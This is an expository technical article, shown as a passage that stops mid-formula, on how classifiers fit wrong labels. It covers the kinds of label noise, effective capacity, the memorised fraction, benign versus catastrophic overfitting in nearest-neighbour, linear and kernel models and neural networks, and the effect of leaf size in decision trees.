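# Model capacity and label noise: how models fit wrong labels and how this is detected

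## What label noise, capacity and memorisation mean

In supervised classification, a model learns to sort inputs into classes from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of medical measurements) with a label that names its class, and training adjusts the model until its predictions agree with the labels. Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, and the noise rate is the fraction of examples that have one. An example's given label is the one recorded in the dataset, and its true label is the one it should have. Training uses only the given labels, so it fits the model to wrong labels in the same way as right ones.

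A flexible enough model can reproduce every label it is given, including the wrong ones. This can badly damage its predictions on new inputs or barely affect them, and accuracy on the training set looks excellent either way. The effect depends on what kinds of errors the labels contain and how much the model can fit given the way it is trained.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some inputs hold too little information for anyone to label them reliably. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists this cause of label noise first, followed by expert mistakes and by classes that are partly a matter of opinion. For example, two specialists who mark the segments of the same electrocardiogram often draw slightly different boundaries. Encoding errors add more noise, at an estimated rate of about 5% in real databases. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*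 (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also names two cheap sources of labels, paid non-experts on crowdsourcing sites and the text around web images, as well as attackers who flip labels on purpose. It cites noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets.

Those rates depend a good deal on how the labels were put together. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image independently. Measured against the dataset's original labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the three reduced the noise rate to 9.03%, while choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three had given one raised it to 40.21%.

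Language models now label data too, and they make many errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines such labels for named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and other things in text. On the OntoNotes training set, the labels had F1 scores between 60.7 and 70.8. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model found. Changing the prompt could change both the number of errors and the mix of error types. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by an ambiguous task, which are largely unavoidable, from errors caused by the annotator. Annotator errors include those due to fatigue and lapses of attention in people, and to poor tuning and technical instability in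 language models.

### Symmetric, asymmetric and input-dependent noise

Write $y$ for the true label, $\tilde y$ for the given label, $x$ for the input and $K$ for the number of classes. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. At noise rate $\delta$,

$$P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)=\begin{cases}1-\delta & \text{if } j=i\\ \delta/(K-1) & \text{if } j\neq i.\end{cases}$$

With ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, a picture of a dog has a 2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels, so "fish" is as likely as "cat".

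Under asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example that people mistake a dog for a cat more readily than for a fish. In the crowd labels for CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that annotators confused trucks and automobiles at a rate of roughly 25% to 30%, far more often than other pairs of classes.

In both patterns the chance of an error depends only on the class, so every dog image is equally likely to be mislabelled. With input-dependent noise, usually called instance-dependent noise in the literature, the probability $P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i,x)$ can also vary with the input. A handwritten 4 with a closed top may well be labelled 9, while a clearly written 4 almost never will be. This example comes from *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), which degraded images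 by known amounts and used a pool of classifiers to label the results. Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in difficulty. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of the paper's datasets in ways that did not appear at comparable noise rates when the errors came from imperfect annotators.

In 2014, Frénay and Kabán considered it unclear which pattern of label noise is the most realistic. Wei and colleagues later compared their workers' errors on CIFAR-10 with noise that depends only on class. They used a statistical test among other checks and concluded that human errors also depend on the image. This matters when interpreting experiments, because many use symmetric noise, which is the easiest kind to produce.

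Symmetric noise can be generated in two ways. Some experimenters draw the replacement label only from the wrong classes, while others draw it from all the classes. With ten classes, the second method gives the correct label one time in ten on average, so a nominal 20% of noise is really 18%. When every label is replaced, the choice of method changes the task. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a small network on the result. Test accuracy was 10.1%, about the same as guessing, when replacements came from all ten classes. It was 0.5% when they came only from the nine wrong classes, because a label that is always wrong still carries information about which class the digit does not belong to, and the network had learned this.

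### Capacity and effective capacity

Capacity is how complex a function a model can represent. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves. If each training example has its own leaf, the tree can store any labels, right or wrong, provided no two examples with different labels have identical inputs. A tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024 leaves, so it could just about fit 1,000 examples this way if the questions split them evenly.

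A neural network passes an input through successive layers of simple units, and its capacity depends on the number of layers (depth) and the number of units in each (width). *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) studies how wide and deep a network must be to match any set of $N$ labelled points. According to an earlier result that the paper cites, a network with on the order of $N^{2/3}$ parameters (adjustable numbers) is enough when the points are not too close together. For a million points, that is around ten thousand parameters, up to a constant factor.

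Such results establish that a suitable setting of the parameters exists. Whether training will find it is another matter, and for that reason Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, distinguish what a model can represent from its effective capacity, which belongs to the model and the training procedure together. If $\mathcal A$ is the whole recipe (this network, this optimiser, this many passes through the data), they define

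$$EC(\mathcal A)=\{h \mid \text{there is a dataset } \mathcal D \text{ such that } h\in\mathcal A(\mathcal D)\},$$

the set of all functions $h$ that the recipe could produce from some dataset. Adding units can enlarge this set, and so can longer training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, generally work in the opposite direction. Two networks of identical width can thus have very different effective capacities. Nor does size translate simply into complexity: as *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) points out, extra layers or units do not bring a proportional increase in the complexity of the fitted model.

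A set of functions is awkward to measure. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced it with a number, the effective model complexity of a training procedure: the largest number of samples on which the procedure reaches, on average, near-zero training error. For a procedure $\mathcal T$, a data distribution $\mathcal D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(\mathcal T)=\max\{\,n \mid \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

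where $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the share of them that the trained model gets wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.1$ and admitted that they had no principled way to choose it.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, used a stricter rule to measure how many samples a network can fit. They trained a network on a small sample and, each time it reached 100% training accuracy, started afresh with a larger one until it failed. They repeated each failed run three more times to rule out bad luck. They also checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, since stopping too early would understate how many samples the network could fit. Networks often fitted far fewer samples than they had parameters. Convolutional networks, a design suited to images, could fit more samples than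 they had parameters, but only with the real labels. With random labels, both convolutional and fully connected networks fitted markedly fewer samples.

Wrong labels take more capacity to fit than correct ones. Correct labels follow a shared pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern fits many of them at once, but it has to fit each random label as a separate exception. Frénay and Kabán report the same effect in decision trees, which can grow more nodes when the labels are noisy.

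A model that fits every training label, right or wrong, interpolates the training set. The interpolation threshold is the smallest capacity at which a model can do this. Adding label noise raises the threshold because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. In practice, researchers accept a near-perfect fit. Baygorrea and Gomes, for instance, count a network as interpolating once it reaches 99.9% training accuracy.

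### Overfitting, bias and variance

*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. Techniques that counter overfitting are called regularisation. They include dropout, weight decay, limiting a decision tree's depth and stopping training early.

The classical explanation of overfitting uses two quantities. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training a model on each. Bias is the gap between the average of these models' predictions and the correct value. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter from one training set to the next. For squared error the two add up exactly,

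$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction and $\sigma^2$ is randomness in the outcome itself, which no model can remove. Classification error does not split so neatly, but the intuition carries over. Symmetric noise acts largely through variance: another draw of the data would put the errors on other examples, and a model that fits them would change accordingly. Asymmetric noise can add bias as well, because a labelling process that keeps calling dogs cats will shift the average prediction.

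In the classical account, increasing a model's capacity lowers bias and raises variance, so error on new data first falls and then rises. Large neural networks often depart from this curve. Their test error can fall again beyond the interpolation threshold, the capacity at which a model can fit every training label. This pattern is called double descent. Interpolation therefore does not imply harmful overfitting. A model may fit every noisy label and still predict new data almost as well as the best possible model, which theorists call benign overfitting.

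### The memorised fraction

Training accuracy measures agreement with the given labels, and so it rewards a model for fitting a wrong label exactly as much as for fitting a right one. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, got around this by looking at the mislabelled examples separately. For each one the model may predict the true label, the wrong given label, or some third class. The memorised fraction $M$ is the share in the middle case. In the notation of Baygorrea and Gomes, with $\mathcal N$ for the set of mislabelled training examples and $\hat y_i$ for the model's prediction on example $i$,

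$$M=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

$M$ can overstate memorisation, because a model can match a wrong label by accident. A model that often confuses trucks with automobiles will match the wrong label on some trucks mislabelled as automobiles, even if it has memorised none of them. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated how large $M$ would be if predictions were independent of which examples were mislabelled. After one pass through MNIST, this chance level was at most 0.021 for symmetric noise at rates up to 80%. When 40% of the labels had been changed to the next digit, it was 0.19, so chance accounted for almost all of the measured $M$ of 0.21.

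Now take 1,000 training examples, 100 of them mislabelled. Training accuracy is a weighted average of two things, the accuracy $A$ on the 900 correctly labelled examples and the memorised fraction:

$$\text{training accuracy}=0.9\,A+0.1\,M.$$

At 100% training accuracy, both terms must be at their maximum, so $M=1$ and the model has reproduced all 100 errors. At 90%, many combinations of the two terms satisfy the equation.

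| Right labels fitted (of 900) | Wrong labels fitted (of 100) | Training accuracy | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 850 | 50 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 800 | 100 | 90% | 1 |

The model in the second row may well be the best of the four. If it predicts the true labels of the 100 mislabelled examples, it is right about all 1,000. The model in the last row fits every wrong label and also misses 100 correctly labelled examples. Both have a training accuracy of 90%, because training accuracy depends on how many labels a model matches, regardless of which ones. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the definition of effective model complexity would also count both as having fitted the data.

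Baygorrea and Gomes gave 20% of the MNIST training images wrong labels and saw results close to the first two rows at different points in a single training run, which they repeated with ten random seeds. After five passes through the data, training accuracy was 79%, $M$ was no higher than 0.03, and accuracy on new digits was near its best value of 97.3%. After 200 passes, training accuracy had risen to 99.2% and $M$ to 0.979, but accuracy on new digits had dropped to 85.5%, so choosing between the two models by training accuracy alone would have selected the worse one.

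Computing $M$ requires the true labels, which an ordinary noisy dataset lacks, and researchers deal with this mainly in four ways. Theorists assume a data source and a noise process, then derive how much fitting the noise must harm performance. Experimenters corrupt trusted labels so that they know which ones are wrong. Researchers studying natural errors first have to find them, usually by paying people to recheck the labels. Tests of detectors measure how well a score computed without true labels can identify the wrong ones.

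## Theory: when fitting wrong labels harms prediction

Theoretical results for models that fit every training label range from no lasting harm to predictions no better than guessing. The outcome depends mostly on how far a wrong label's influence extends beyond its own example.

### Nearest neighbours

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule interpolates any training set without duplicate inputs, and its memorised fraction $M$ is 1. Suppose two classes have a clean boundary, symmetric noise flips 10% of the training labels, and there is enough data that a new point and its nearest neighbour almost always share a true class. The rule then errs when the neighbour's label is wrong, which happens for about 10% of new points.

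If the test labels are just as noisy, the rule's measured error rises to $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$, because the prediction and the test label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. A perfect classifier would have a measured error of 10% on the same test set. The 18% is consistent with the classical result that, given unlimited data, one-nearest-neighbour makes at most twice the lowest achievable error. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, trace this result to Cover and Hart in 1967.

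Taking a majority vote among several neighbours removes most of the harm. With three neighbours, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has probability $3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$. The same calculation gives the other rows below, where each training example counts among its own neighbours.

| Neighbours | Error against true labels | Error against noisy labels | $M$ |
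|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 0.002 |

In this table, the memorised fraction and the error fall together, as the classical account of overfitting predicts, but this relationship does not hold for some other methods.

### How a linear model can absorb noise

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as a weighted sum of its features, $x^\top\theta$. When the weights in $\theta$ outnumber the training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the choice with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights:

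$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to } X\theta=\mathbf y,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $\mathbf y$ their labels. Noise in this setting is a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ added to a numerical label, rather than a flipped class.

Suppose one strong feature, with variance 1, determines the outcome. The inputs also have 10,000 weak, irrelevant features, each with variance 0.0001, and there are 100 training examples. With so many weak features, each example has a nearly unique pattern across them. The minimum-norm solution can fit the noise in one label by putting a tiny weight on every feature in that example's pattern. A new input has a different pattern, so the contributions from these tiny weights almost cancel. Fitting the noise in all 100 labels adds a squared error of about $100/10{,}000$, or 1%, of the noise variance. Noise also shifts the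 strong feature's weight a little, which adds roughly another 1%. The model therefore fits every noisy label and still predicts almost as well as it would with the true weights.

For the general case, let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, which measure how many directions are left after the first $k$, allowing for their unequal variances:

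$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant. This splits the directions into $k^*$ important ones and a tail of unimportant ones. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise costs $\sigma^2(k^*/n+n/R_{k^*})$ in extra squared error. With the inputs scaled so that $\lambda_1=1$, overfitting is benign if, as $n$ grows,

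$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0.$$

A small $r_0/n$ means the total variance is small compared with the number of examples. If this ratio were large, the minimum-norm fit would spread the real pattern over the weak features too and lose part of it. A small $k^*/n$ means few directions are important, so the noise in each averages out over many examples. A small $n/R_{k^*}$ means the unimportant directions far outnumber the examples. In the example above, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

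These conditions are strict. If the input distribution is fixed and infinite-dimensional, with variances $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, so the variances must shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more patterns of variances qualify when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

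A model that fits wrong labels but still predicts well can depend heavily on individual labels. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one example can visibly change the fitted function while leaving its average error nearly the same, because most of the change lies in directions that matter little for prediction. Sensitivity to a wrong label is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the label harms prediction.

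### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. Let $\mathcal R_n$ be the expected error after training on $n$ examples, $R^*$ the lowest error any classifier can reach, and $K$ the number of classes. Then overfitting is

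- benign if $\mathcal R_n\to R^*$,
- tempered if $\mathcal R_n$ settles strictly between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$,
- catastrophic if $\mathcal R_n\to1-1/K$, the error of a random guess.

One-nearest-neighbour is tempered because, in the example, its error against noisy labels settles at 18%, where the best possible is 10%. Barzilai and colleagues define catastrophic overfitting more broadly, as overfitting where the error against true labels can stay above some fixed positive level however low the noise rate is. Under the original definition, a rule that memorises the training set and predicts the same class everywhere else could count as tempered.

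One old method covers all three cases. It lets every training example vote on a new point $x$, with more weight for closer examples:

$$\hat h_\beta(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{\|x-x_i\|^{\beta}}\Big),\qquad y_i\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

At a training point the distance is zero and the weight infinite, so the rule always returns the given label there, and its memorised fraction is 1 for every $\beta$. Elsewhere, the $i$-th nearest example in $d$ dimensions gets a weight roughly proportional to $i^{-\beta/d}$. If $\beta>d$, these weights shrink so fast that a fixed number of near neighbours decides the vote. A wrong label then causes errors in the region around it, and Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered, with an error at most about proportional to the noise rate. If $\beta<d$, distant examples outweigh near ones and the rule can miss the shape of the classes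 altogether, so overfitting is catastrophic. If $\beta=d$ exactly, overfitting is benign, as Devroye and colleagues had proved in 1998, because more and more neighbours influence the vote as data accumulates, and each wrong label affects only a shrinking region around its point. Knowing that a model has fitted every wrong label is therefore not enough to predict which of the three outcomes will occur.

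These examples do not contradict classical learning theory. Many of its guarantees limit the gap between training error and test error. For a model that fits labels with 10% symmetric noise, this gap is at least 10 points on equally noisy test data, however good the model is. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the theorems remain true but their conditions are not met, because the class of models is not simple and the algorithm does not trade fit for simplicity. It prefers the term "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

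To find out which case is typical, Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels using a measure of similarity between inputs called a kernel. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the squared error on noisy test data settles at $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the best possible error. For the Laplace kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha=1+1/d$, so in ten dimensions fitting the noise raises the error 10% above the best possible. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its error grows without limit. A fixed penalty on large weights makes the fit benign, but the model then no longer interpolates the training labels. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched it closely.

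They then trained residual networks (ResNets, a standard design for image recognition) until they fitted every label in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles. Test error rose with the noise rate, and larger training sets did not reduce it to zero. On this and similar tasks, the error measured against true labels approached a linear function of the noise rate with a slope of about one, so each further percentage point of flipped labels lowered accuracy by about one point. One-nearest-neighbour classification behaves the same way. They used only datasets of moderate size and leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

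### When parameters only mildly outnumber examples

Most proofs of benign overfitting in classification assume that parameters far outnumber examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied the case where the ratio $r=p/n$ of parameters to examples is a constant above 1. Their two classes are Gaussians centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ dimensions. They flip each label with probability $\rho$. A linear classifier trained for long enough converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the given labels by the widest gap.

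With correct labels, this classifier's error shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With noisy labels, its error against the true labels is, with high probability, at least

$$\min\Big\{\Phi(-2),\ \frac{\rho}{c\,r}\,e^{-c\,r/\rho}\Big\}$$

for every sample size, where $\Phi(-2)\approx0.023$ and $c$ is an unspecified constant. At some earlier point in the same training run, the error does shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

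The theorem shows that the harm persists, but its lower bound on that harm can be tiny. With $\rho=0.2$, $r=2$ and $c=1$, the bound is about five errors in a million. It also falls as $r$ rises, which is consistent with the older results for heavily overparameterised models. Evidence that the harm is large has to come from experiments.

Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, until it interpolated, and its performance on held-out data did not deteriorate. They also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, for 500 passes instead of the usual 90, and held-out performance was best in the middle of the run. They therefore call the overfitting benign on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. By "benign" they mean only that held-out performance does not drop as the model fits more training examples, which is much easier to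 satisfy than $\mathcal R_n\to R^*$.

They attribute the contrast to ImageNet's wrong and ambiguous labels and its lower ratio of parameters to examples. Their networks have around ten million parameters, or about ten per ImageNet image and 200 per CIFAR-10 image. The datasets differ in many other respects, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause. In better-controlled follow-up experiments, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Held-out accuracy rose and then dropped steeply during training, and the drop was sharper at higher noise rates. With the noise rate fixed at 20%, they widened the network up to fourfold. Accuracy at the end of training improved with width, while accuracy at the best point of each run hardly changed. Extra width therefore reduced the harm from fitting wrong labels. However, a theorem on the variance of random-feature models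 implies that width can raise test loss again when noise is high relative to the amount of data.

Other theory favours stopping before interpolation, including proofs that models fit the general pattern before individual wrong labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the number of examples needed to get close to the best possible error rate grows polynomially for early-stopped training but exponentially for any method that interpolates.

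In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report contrary evidence. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, plus 1,400 images of automobiles randomly labelled cat or dog. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually declined as the network fitted the automobiles. Larger and deeper networks reached their best accuracy after fitting every random label. The pattern persisted when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, so it did not depend on automobiles looking so different that a network might fit them without affecting its other predictions.

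They also found a kernel model in which this provably happens. Its kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule behind the correct labels, and a nonlinear part, which can fit individual labels. If the nonlinear part is too weak, the noise ends up in the directions that encode the rule, so training should stop early. If it is stronger than necessary, test error falls until the model interpolates (fits every training label exactly), but ends higher than with a better-balanced kernel. At the boundary between these two cases, the interpolating model has lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

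These results conflict less than they seem to. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare the end of a run with earlier points in the same run, so a network could predict best at the end of its run and still predict worse than one trained on correct labels. Their training sets were also small, with up to about 100 parameters per image, and Wen and colleagues found that wider networks suffered less damage to prediction late in training. How training gives a deep network the balance that is built into the kernel model remains unexplained.

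### Rare examples and wrong labels

The results so far treat fitting wrong labels as a harm to be tolerated. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner sometimes needs to fit them. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species seen from particular angles. Many real datasets have a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones. A training set of $n$ examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

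Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, which will probably turn up again in new data, so fitting the label pays off. Others come from subpopulations so rare that fitting them gains nothing. A single example does not reveal which kind it is. Feldman proves that, if the labels are correct,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{number of singletons not fitted}),$$

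where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten balanced classes, a learner that only guesses on singletons gives up about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

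A learner may be unable to tell a rare example from a mislabelled one, because in both cases the label disagrees with what the rest of the data would suggest. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, calls the two statistically indistinguishable at training time. Feldman extends his bound to noisy labels by multiplying the added error from each unfitted singleton by a confidence margin. This margin is the probability that the given label is right minus that of the next most likely label, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose random draws from all ten classes replace 20% of the labels, and nothing else in the data helps predict the singletons' labels. Each given label is then right with probability 82%, each alternative has probability 2%, and the margin is 0.8. Out of 100 singletons, a learner that fits them all gets 82 right on average, compared with 10 for one that guesses.

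This justifies less than the phrase "memorisation is necessary" suggests. The gain comes from fitting the 82 correct labels. Fitting the 18 wrong ones harms prediction, and the learner does so only because it cannot tell which they are. Feldman compares every learner with the best one that has the same information, so the theorem gives no reason to keep a label that a second annotator has shown to be wrong. The theorem also does not cover a wrong label on an ordinary photograph of a dog, where thousands of similar pictures indicate the true class. Feldman says that memorising such a label is unnecessary and can be harmful. Ignoring singletons also adds negligible error if no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$.

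Experiments support the part about rare examples. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i\mid\text{trained with } i]-P[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i\mid\text{trained without } i].$$

This applies to both right and wrong labels, whereas $M$ covers only the wrong ones. Feldman and Zhang estimated the score for image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The high-scoring examples were a mix of mislabelled images, outliers, and unusual but correctly labelled images. Removing them significantly lowered accuracy, and many had a visually similar image in the test set that the model then got wrong. Because the removed examples included both right and wrong labels, the drop in accuracy does not show that the wrong labels helped.

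*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet examples by self-influence, a measure related to memorisation that captures how strongly an example affects the model's prediction for that same example. It then retrained a ResNet50 after removing examples from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Removing those with low self-influence harmed prediction more. Memorised examples can therefore be useful but contribute less per example than typical ones.

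Researchers also disagree about what Feldman's score measures. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured memorisation by how well a network could predict random labels attached to its training images, and found no correlation with Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising, whereas Feldman's score also depends on whether the label can be predicted from the rest of the data.

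*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising errors may degrade a model when the noise rate is high. It also considers it unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

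### Assumptions that separate the theory from practice

Many benign-overfitting theorems require inputs to have more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but 3,072 numbers per image, and collecting more images does not add dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks concern extremely high-dimensional data, and studies data of fixed dimension because it is often more realistic.

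The models are also simpler than practical ones. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs are built from statistically independent components, which they note is untrue even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly. Wen and colleagues say it is unclear how a parameter count in their linear model translates to a neural network. Small changes to a model can matter too. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, Kondo (2025) found that when a constant term is added to a linear classifier, a benign fit requires extra conditions on the data. These conditions are strictest under label noise, and in some cases they raise the number of dimensions needed.

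Averaging over neighbours relies on correct labels being in the majority everywhere, as they are when a fixed 10% of labels flip at random. This may be the assumption that matters most for real labels, because human errors cluster on particular inputs. Suppose that annotators call a certain kind of truck an automobile 60% of the time. One-nearest-neighbour then gets 60% of those trucks wrong, a vote among three neighbours gets 65% wrong, and the error approaches 100% as the number of neighbours grows. A method that smooths away isolated errors will learn the wrong label for these trucks because most of them carry it.

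## Experiments on decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree predicts by majority vote among the training examples in a leaf, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does among nearby examples. The effect of one wrong label therefore depends on how many examples share its leaf. Experimenters can control that number directly, which makes trees convenient for studying how capacity and label noise interact.

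### How a wrong label gets a leaf of its own

Training begins with all the examples in one group. The algorithm tries many possible questions, such as whether a patient is older than 49, and keeps the one that makes the labels within the two resulting groups most uniform. It then splits each of those groups in the same way. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group's labels are, equals $2p(1-p)$ for two classes, where $p$ is the share of one class. It is zero when all the labels are the same. A tree grown without limits keeps splitting until every leaf has zero impurity.

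Suppose a group contains 20 healthy patients, one of each age from 41 to 60, and a clerk has recorded the 50-year-old as ill. Because the labels are mixed, the tree splits the group at 49.5 and again at 50.5. The 50-year-old is now alone in a leaf, and the tree predicts illness for any new patient who reaches that leaf. Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, points out that such splits also separate the correctly labelled examples on either side. This fragments the data and leaves fewer examples for later splits.

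### Leaf size, depth limits and pruning

Suppose that noise flips 20% of the labels in a two-class problem, and that all the examples in a leaf truly belong to one class. A leaf with $n$ examples, where $n$ is odd, predicts the wrong class if more than half of its labels are wrong:

$$P(\text{leaf wrong})=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{\,n-k}.$$

The same reasoning gives the memorised fraction $M$. The tree predicts a mislabelled example's wrong label only if enough of the other labels in its leaf are wrong too.

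| Examples in leaf | Leaf wrong, 20% noise | $M$, 20% noise | Leaf wrong, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.18 | 32% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 25% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 17% |

With 20% label noise, using leaves of 11 examples removes nearly all the harm from the noise, but with 40% noise, even a leaf of 21 examples predicts the wrong class about one time in six.

The calculation treats the leaf's boundaries as fixed, but wrong labels can also move them, as in the example of the 50-year-old. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) divides a tree's variability into a part due to the votes within leaves and a part due to changes in the tree's structure. It also notes that noise-correction methods from deep learning have brought only limited benefits to trees.

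A minimum leaf size is the most direct safeguard, because a tree whose leaves must each hold at least 11 examples cannot isolate a single one. A depth limit is less precise because it restricts the number of leaves, not their size. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so 1,000 examples average at least 31 per leaf, but a leaf can still hold just one example.

Cost-complexity pruning grows the full tree first and then removes splits that contribute too little. It looks for the subtree $T$ that minimises

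$$R(T)+\alpha\,|T|,$$

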